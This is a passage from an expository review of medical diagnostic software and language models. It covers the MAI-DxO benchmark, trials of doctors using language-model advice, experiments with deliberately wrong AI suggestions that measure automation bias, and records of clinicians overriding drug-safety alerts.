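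General programs avoided the narrow scope, but they needed enormous knowledge bases. Miller reports that a volunteer working on INTERNIST-I typically spent two to four weeks full-time on one disease, and that the whole effort took about 50 person-years. Even so, the program could not properly represent the order of events. Appendicitis often begins with pain around the navel, which moves to the lower right within hours. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had pain in the lower right for months before developing pain around the navel. The program received nearly the same findings for both, apart from a label marking the pain as acute or chronic. Pople designed new methods to handle time and severity, but Myers, who had led work on the knowledge base, estimated that supplying the data for them would take another "person-century".

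Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, criticised the role that these programs gave to doctors, who were expected to enter everything about the patient and then wait for a diagnosis. They argued that the doctor knows the patient and can tell which facts matter, while the program has only what someone typed in. They wanted the user to stay in control and use the program for whatever part of the problem was difficult. QMR followed this approach and could serve as a reference book as well as a consultant.

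In the oracle model, the program produces a diagnosis, so it comes closer to replacing the doctor's judgement than a drug alert does. It led to little automation creep because few doctors consulted it. Consulting it took a deliberate decision and several minutes of typing, so a busy doctor had no reason to do so for a patient whose diagnosis seemed clear. Because of this inconvenience, doctors kept making the decision themselves even when the program was more accurate.

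### Microsoft's test on difficult cases

More than 40 years after the INTERNIST-I evaluation, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases from the same series into interactive exercises for *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only on request. Another model marks the diagnosis against the published answer.

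If someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Made-up results could have introduced errors, but physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic, and none that gave away the diagnosis.

Microsoft's program, MAI-DxO, instructs a language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of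 $3,431. With the panel, the model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the underlying model. o3 alone solved 78.6% of the cases, and the panel raised this to 81.9% and cut average costs from $7,850 to $4,735. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 49.3% without the panel. The 21 American and British generalists in the same study averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them reached 41%. But the researchers had barred them from using any online source, partly because the published answers were online.

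In the version published in *Science* in October 2026, some doctors could use textbooks and online references. MAI-DxO scored 83% on the complex cases, compared with 36% for these doctors and 22% for those without references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. The gap was smaller on the typical cases, at 33 percentage points instead of 47, but still large.

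The result depends partly on which doctors the program is compared with, as it did in 1982. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. The doctors who discussed the INTERNIST-I cases found 81% of the diagnoses, though their cases were different from MAI-DxO's and they had the full record. MAI-DxO is clearly better at these exercises than an individual generalist, but the study did not test it against a hospital team.

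The complex cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A program that looks hard for rare diseases could do well on this test and still send many healthy people for unnecessary scans.

Microsoft's researchers designed the exercise to be more realistic than an exam question. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who leads the company's health unit, in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Unlike most earlier tests, this one includes gathering information. But the Gatekeeper answers questions in clear clinical language, whereas real patients may forget things, misunderstand the question or be too ill to answer.

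### Doctors working with a language model

MAI-DxO worked alone, so its scores don't measure how doctors would use its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this with an earlier model, GPT-4. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. Experts marked each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

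These doctors had access to a program that was much better at the task than they were, and it barely changed their results. One proposed explanation was that they lacked skill and experience in writing prompts. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and marking scheme but wrote the instructions for GPT-4 themselves. These instructions made it compare its own analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis, including the doctor's. The doctor could then discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

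The trial randomly assigned 70 doctors to two versions of this process. In one, the doctor saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, the doctor answered first and then received the model's analysis as a second opinion. Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The 75% score for doctors without AI came from the second-opinion group's first answers. That group's seven-point gain was therefore measured on the same doctors before and after they saw the analysis, and a second look at the case might have helped a little even without advice.

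Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 trial to the design of the collaboration. That is plausible, but their trial had no group that used the ordinary chatbot, and its participants also knew the technology better. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in their trial.

A trial in Pakistan suggests that familiarity with language models matters. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all the doctors received training in language models before researchers randomly gave half of them access to one. Doctors with access scored 71.4%, and those without scored 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors using it.

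The last column of the table shows how far the assisted doctors closed the gap between the unaided doctors and the model. The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are means, so the comparison is rough.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | About 10% |
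| Everett and colleagues, model second | 75% | 82% | 87% | About 60% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | About 80% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% | About 70% |

Doctors in the 2024 trial largely kept to their own judgement and did worse as a result. In the later trials, doctors' scores moved most of the way towards the model's. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or they may simply have copied the answers. The scores are consistent with either explanation, so experiments with deliberately wrong advice are a better test.

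Everett and colleagues provide some clues in their session records. In the second-opinion group, 14 of the 43 doctors had no discussion with the model beyond entering the case and their answers, but all 14 changed an answer after reading its analysis. Others checked its work. One doctor noticed that the model had described the patient as feverish when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold for a fever. The advice also sometimes made answers worse. In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

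Asking the doctor to answer first kept the doctor's initial opinion independent of the model's, but the doctor's answers then influenced the model. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the doctor went first with 29 in which the model did. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first cases and 3% of the model-first cases, even though the model had been instructed to ignore the doctor's answers. A doctor who sees the model agree may therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent confirmation.

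Showing doctors the model's conclusions first avoids that problem, and doctors in that group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A hospital that went by these results would probably choose that order, but its doctors would then begin each case with the software's list of diseases, which is a form of pre-emption. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors find the model's conclusions more persuasive when they see them before forming their own.

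The doctor's contribution may be easier to preserve in treatment decisions. In *Better Together*, Mitchell (2025) describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five hypothetical patients, weighing risks, costs and the patients' preferences. Doctors with a chatbot scored higher than those without one, and about the same as the chatbot alone. The answers of doctors with a chatbot could have caused mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the other doctors, but the potential for severe harm was nearly identical. Doctors with a chatbot also spent almost two minutes longer on each case. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, suggested that the chatbot may have helped partly by making them slow down. If so, a clinic that adopted a chatbot to save time would lose that benefit.

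### Which of the old barriers remain

Data entry is no longer much of an obstacle, because language models can read ordinary notes. The second version of AI Consult at Penda's clinics does so automatically at every visit. The newer tools also cover a wider range of diseases. MAI-DxO handled cases ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to rare tumours, and nobody had to write disease profiles for it. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case.

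The probability of each disease still differs between hospitals, and tests on published cases can't show whether a model adjusts for this. A program's answers may also have become harder to check. MYCIN's users could inspect the rules that had produced an answer, whereas Everett and colleagues found that their model could recommend different next tests to different doctors for the same case.

MAI-DxO is also a stronger form of the oracle that Miller and Masarie criticised. They objected partly because a program had only the information the doctor chose to enter. MAI-DxO chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and in Microsoft's exercises it needs no doctor. The system by Everett and colleagues is closer to what Miller and Masarie wanted, because it uses the doctor's reasoning. Yet on average it scored no higher than the model alone, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy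 on written cases would have little reason to pay for the doctor's time.

These tests can show that a program is more accurate than particular doctors on particular cases. However, the doctors taking part have no other patients waiting and no liability for the result, and nobody is treated on the basis of their answers. The tests therefore give little indication of how often doctors would consult the program in practice, how closely they would check its advice after it had been right for a year, or whether patients would live longer.

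EconoTimes reports that in Microsoft's next study, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. This should show how accurate the program is with real patients. But if the physicians never see the program's conclusions, the study can't show whether they would defer to them.

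## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Researchers can give doctors deliberately wrong advice to test whether they check a machine's output or copy it. Doctors who copy the advice will repeat a mistake they might have noticed by checking the advice against the case.

In the full version of the experiment, clinicians judge some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. The drop in accuracy from no advice to wrong advice measures how far they rely on the advice. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time without advice, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Many experiments leave out the cases without advice, so they would show only the 35-point difference between 85% and 50%, which combines the 20 points of harm from wrong advice with 15 points of help from correct advice.

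Researchers test for commission errors by having the software recommend something wrong, such as a diagnosis the patient doesn't have, and counting how many clinicians follow it. They test for omission errors by having the software miss a real problem, such as a tumour, and counting how many clinicians miss it too. Clinicians also miss some tumours when working without the software, so the second count means little unless it is compared with how many miss the problem unaided.

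### Early experiments

Electrocardiographs record the heart's electrical activity, and many also print a suggested interpretation for the doctor. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes mistakes in these interpretations as common. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues published an early test of how the interpretations influence doctors. In a later experiment, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single correct suggestion made readers more accurate, and a single incorrect one made them substantially less accurate. Readers' confidence had little relation to their accuracy.

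*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) summarises two other early studies. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found evidence of omission errors in mammography, where readers overlooked cancers that the software had failed to mark. Goddard and colleagues (2014) studied commission errors by asking general practitioners what they would prescribe in a series of scenarios. Some doctors changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice, a statistically significant effect. Harder scenarios made the doctors less accurate without advice, but no more likely to follow wrong advice.

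Lyell and colleagues then measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree nine scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario included one order that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios, the software flagged the dangerous order. In another third, it missed that order and flagged a safe medicine instead. In the rest, students knew they had no alerts.

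Without alerts, students missed the dangerous order 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%, but when the software failed to flag the order, students missed it 77.8% of the time. False alarms had a larger effect than missing alerts. Students left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% of those without alerts.

The researchers had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines had no detectable effect on automation bias, although the longer lists were not much harder than the shorter ones even without alerts.

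The software could still have been worth having. Students missed 8.3% of the dangerous orders it flagged and 77.8% of those it didn't, compared with 49.1% when they worked without it. At these rates, a system that flagged more than about 41% of dangerous orders would reduce the total number missed. This assumes that students would trust such a poor system as much as they trusted the one in the experiment, and it ignores the harm from false alarms.

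These students obeyed false alarms far more readily than hospital prescribers, who dismiss most of their alerts. Experience with the software may explain much of the difference. The students had seen few alerts and had been told they were highly accurate, whereas a prescriber on a busy ward may have dismissed hundreds of trivial ones. The omission result may apply better to hospitals, since prescribers who ignore alerts may still rely on the absence of one.

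### Radiologists and wrong readings

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

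Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group miscategorized more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

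All of these are commission errors, including any in which a radiologist accepted too low a category and so might have missed a cancer. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice could send healthy women for further tests. The inexperienced group averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the most experienced.

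The fall from about 80% to 20% compares wrong advice with correct advice, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy compared with no advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and the correct ones raised it by 20.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and once without it. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless. The three inexperienced radiologists rated these spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with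 them. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the marks and 21 times with them. The three most experienced radiologists rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both times.

The same software also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms across all 20 scans without it and 100% with it. All three groups read faster with the software, and the average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Clinicians in these experiments may therefore sometimes have followed advice to avoid blame rather than because they trusted it.

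Taib and colleagues (2026), whose experiment is reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), tested omission errors with ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service. The readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers looked less often and for less time at cases in which the AI had missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This fits the explanation that people use the machine's output in place of their own search. If so, warning readers to weigh the evidence more carefully would do little, because they would have barely looked at it.

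Experience does not consistently protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, automation bias was highest among medical students and absent among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. But *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 11 studies of how expertise affected clinicians' actions, and in only four did experts agree with the software less often than novices did. The other seven showed no clear relationship. This may be partly because experts can recognise an error only in cases they would have judged correctly themselves.

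### Biased models and trained doctors

Randomly planted errors resemble a tool that occasionally fails, whereas a biased model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, for example about patients of a certain age. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested such models on several hundred clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail.

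According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians in the experiment were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised this to 75.9%, while those from a biased model lowered it to 61.7%, a loss about four times as large as the gain. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way.

Language models add two complications, since they can generate arguments for a wrong answer and doctors often choose when to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in *NEJM AI*. The study tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output.

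The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All of them could use conventional resources and could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received these recommendations unchanged, and the other received versions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

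The group with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9%, and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the three flawed cases account for the whole adjusted difference, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Its recommendations could not have misled the others, so the loss among those who consulted it was probably larger.

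### Whether the machine matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that wrong information from any source may produce this result. A doctor who reads a mistaken textbook entry, or hears a confident colleague name the wrong disease, might do just as badly. If so, the experiment shows that doctors are suggestible but provides little evidence about automation.

The trial could not rule this out. Its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), shows that both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial had no comparison group working without it. It also had no group that received the same errors from a human source. Several other experiments lack one or both of these comparisons. In the table, a dash means the experiment reported no result for that condition.

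| Experiment and measure | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong or missing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues: dangerous orders caught | 51% | 92% | 22% |
| Lyell and colleagues: safe medicines prescribed | 93% | 95% | 36% |
| Taib and colleagues: cancers found that the AI had missed | 71% | – | 39% |
| Jabbour and colleagues: correct diagnoses | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct categories, inexperienced | – | 80% | 20% |
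| Dratsch and colleagues: correct categories, most experienced | – | 82% | 46% |
| Qazi and colleagues: reasoning score, with errors in half the cases | – | 85% | 73% |

A better trial would have four groups working on the same cases. One would receive no advice, one correct advice from an AI, one wrong advice from an AI, and one the same wrong advice, word for word, presented as a colleague's opinion. If the two groups given wrong advice did equally badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that the source makes no difference. If doctors made more errors when they believed the advice came from an AI, the extra errors would be evidence of automation bias in the strict sense.

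Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run part of this experiment in *Do as AI say*. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine doctors eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six of the X-rays and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

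Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at rejecting its errors. What doctors say about their trust in a tool may therefore not reliably indicate how they use it.

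The averages also hide large differences between individuals. About 42% of the doctors from internal and emergency medicine gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, as did 28% of the radiologists. Another 28% of the radiologists were right both times. Each person had only two such cases, so some of this variation must be luck.

This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but the experiment changed only the label. In practice, advice from software also differs from a colleague's in when and how often it arrives. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, while software can give its answer first. Software can also comment on every patient, and a faulty version can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Even if doctors are equally suggestible whatever the source, software can mislead them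 far more often. For automation creep, this may matter more than whether the errors should be called automation bias. But the dispute affects the choice of remedy, because a warning about AI won't help much if doctors tend to accept any advice they get before forming their own opinion.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Explanations** are the most common proposal, but there is only weak evidence that showing why the software reached a conclusion helps clinicians spot faulty reasoning. In Jabbour's experiment, adding explanations to the biased model's predictions raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites an experiment with a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations.

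Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more encouraging result. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, using the language model GPT-4's own errors rather than planted ones. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Accuracy was 5 points higher with a diagnosis alone and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but neither difference was statistically significant.

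Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. The benefit probably came mostly from cases where the model was right and its reasoning persuaded radiologists. The model was also somewhat more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, but the benefit to radiologists remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

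When the model listed five diagnoses, radiologists gave its wrong first choice in 80% of these cases. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. The longer answer may have made the model seem more thorough without giving radiologists a better way to check it. The comparison between formats is rough because the model did not make exactly the same mistakes in each.

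Training has not solved the problem either. Lyell and colleagues note that earlier researchers had little success teaching people about automation bias, exposing them to the machine's failures or prompting them to verify its output. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of training and still followed its errors. However, Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of those errors without eliminating it.

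**Warning cues** did better in a trial that the same team posted in June 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test. The other rated the accuracy of the recommendation for each case, with a number and a coloured traffic light. This rating was an average from three language models of different families.

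Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain was roughly half the size of the loss in the team's earlier trial, although the doctors and the model were different. Because the physicians saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped.

The traffic light also gave the physicians new information, since it was based on three other models' assessments of the answer. They may have studied the doubtful cases more carefully, or they may have relied on several models instead of one. Planting errors in the traffic light would distinguish these possibilities. If physicians accepted a wrong recommendation because the light was green, the light would have improved their scores without making them better at checking.

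Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. When a researcher changes a correct ChatGPT answer into a wrong one, the other models may well disagree with it. But similar models could share ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the light might then be green when the doctor most needs a warning. A hospital considering this remedy would need to test it on real errors.

A simpler warning had a delayed effect in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. On samples where the AI was wrong, people using it erred 35% of the time without the warning and 32% with it, compared with 4% for people without the AI. In the second phase, error rates on the same type of sample were 24% without the warning, 15% with it and 6% for people who had never had the AI. The task was much easier than a diagnosis,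 so clinicians might respond differently.

Interpreting a case before seeing the AI's advice may limit the harm when that advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI feedback and could change their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are much smaller than those in most of the experiments that showed the advice from the start. But the experiments also differed in their images, participants and errors, so only a trial that randomly varied the order could show how much of the difference comes from answering first.

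Dratsch suggested other measures in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, published as *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. These include showing the probability of each output and making sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment did not test these measures. Well-calibrated probabilities could help doctors concentrate on doubtful cases, but a confident error would still look like a correct answer.

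### From the experiment to the clinic

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks. A participant who reads a written case can't examine the patient, ask another question or wait to see whether the symptoms change, any of which could reveal that the advice is wrong. As in the tests of programs against doctors, no patient is at risk, which may make participants check the advice less than they would at work, and nobody else is waiting, which may make them check it more. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

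The planted error rates are also much higher than most hospitals would tolerate. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, and inexperienced radiologists had responded to correct and incorrect suggestions as they did in the experiment, they would have chosen the right category about 77% of the time instead of about 62%. A good tool is therefore likely to do much less total harm than the experiments suggest.

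However, clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A clinician who receives three wrong suggestions in ten has a good chance of noticing a problem, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which clinicians' trust fell significantly after they encountered mistakes. An experiment with a high error rate could therefore overstate the total harm while understating the chance that a clinician misses any one mistake.

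Clinicians' reliance on advice also varies greatly from one setting to another, so no single figure from these experiments applies to clinicians in general. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues on 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement and gave more weight to correct advice than to incorrect advice.

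A few studies of real patients partly test whether these errors also occur outside experiments. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined electrocardiograms from Swedish primary care on which software had diagnosed one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of 988 patients (9%). Doctors failed to correct 36 of the 89 errors (about 40%), and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they did not need. Some of the doctors might have made the same mistake without the software, and the researchers were limited to what the records contained. Still, the study shows that doctors also let false software diagnoses stand when real patients are at risk.

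*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of direct copying in a trial with real patients. The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a note was written by a doctor who had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors did not copy wholesale, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid little attention to the chatbot. The researchers also did not plant errors.

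The greatest limitation of these experiments for studying automation creep is that they were short. The ChatGPT trial lasted 75 minutes, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw only 10 correct suggestions before the first errors could appear. The experiments show that a tool can mislead clinicians who have just started using it, but they can't show whether the same clinicians would check it less after a year of mostly correct advice, or would learn its weaknesses and check it better.

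Short experiments can't detect a gradual decline in the share of errors that clinicians catch. A hospital could test for one by inserting a few known errors into the output of a tool in daily use, with a second clinician ready to correct them before they affected a patient. If the share that clinicians caught fell over the year while their workload and the difficulty of the errors stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of such a decline.

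## Alert records and the habit of overriding

The experiments with wrong advice were short, but hospital systems have recorded clinicians' responses to alerts for years. These records show the opposite problem, with clinicians rejecting most warnings from prescribing software, including some that could have prevented harm.

### What the software records

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks a database for known interactions with the patient's other medicines. If it finds one, and the hospital hasn't switched that warning off, an alert opens before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or continue, and some systems prompt for a reason if the doctor continues. The log typically stores the drugs, the time, the user and the response.

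The log can't show whether the doctor read the alert. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), the leader of an electronic prescribing project at a Rotterdam hospital recalls doctors admitting that they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings.

The log also doesn't record what the doctor does next. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, and the alert prompts her to order an extra blood test. The alert worked, but the log records an override if she keeps the prescription. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the most common reason for an override was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%, but that reason doesn't show whether the prescriber took precautions.

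### How often clinicians override

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and colleagues, 2009) analysed 233,537 alerts shown to 2,872 clinicians in three US states, and found that they accepted 9.2% of drug interaction alerts and 23% of allergy alerts.

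More recently, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts. Some systems have higher rates. In 2023, clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts in the study that recorded their reasons, and 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*. These two figures come from different systems than the older ones, so they don't prove that overriding has increased.

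Clinicians accept some alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). The study's figures imply that they accepted 96% of alerts when the patient had no record of taking this type of painkiller, but only 40% when the patient had taken one before. Isaac and colleagues also found that clinicians were much less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had previously received the drug.

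Overriding an alert is often sensible. If a patient has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble, the doctor has some evidence that the patient tolerates the combination. But that evidence can go out of date, for example if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription.

### When an override is justified

To find out whether clinicians are neglecting alerts, researchers have to examine patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. AHRQ PSNet (2019) summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings, in which clinicians overrode 81% of alerts for hospital inpatients. Independent reviewers considered more than 96% of the overrides in the study appropriate. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Nanji and colleagues studied several types of medication alert at a 793-bed hospital and found that clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts,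 but that only about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

The second study had a lower override rate than the first, but its figures imply more inappropriate overrides, about 29 per 100 alerts compared with about 3. An override rate therefore can't serve as a measure of neglect. The alerts and the reviewers' criteria differed between the studies, so these figures don't show that one group of clinicians was more careful.

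How often overrides are appropriate varies greatly with the type of alert. In Nanji's study, only 2.2% of overrides of warnings about patients' kidney function were appropriate. Across the studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for an agreed way to measure alert fatigue and found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined it in measurable terms. They propose looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They also argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would be stronger evidence of fatigue, because clinicians would be ignoring important and trivial warnings alike.

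By that standard, the evidence is mixed. In one hospital covered by the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of the most serious overdose alerts but 85% of the most serious interaction alerts, so they were not dismissing everything. In the recent allergy study, however, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Isaac and colleagues found that clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts and about 7% of the rest. Either the clinicians were no longer paying much attention to severity, or the software's severity ratings were a poor guide to the danger for a particular patient.

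### Overload or habituation

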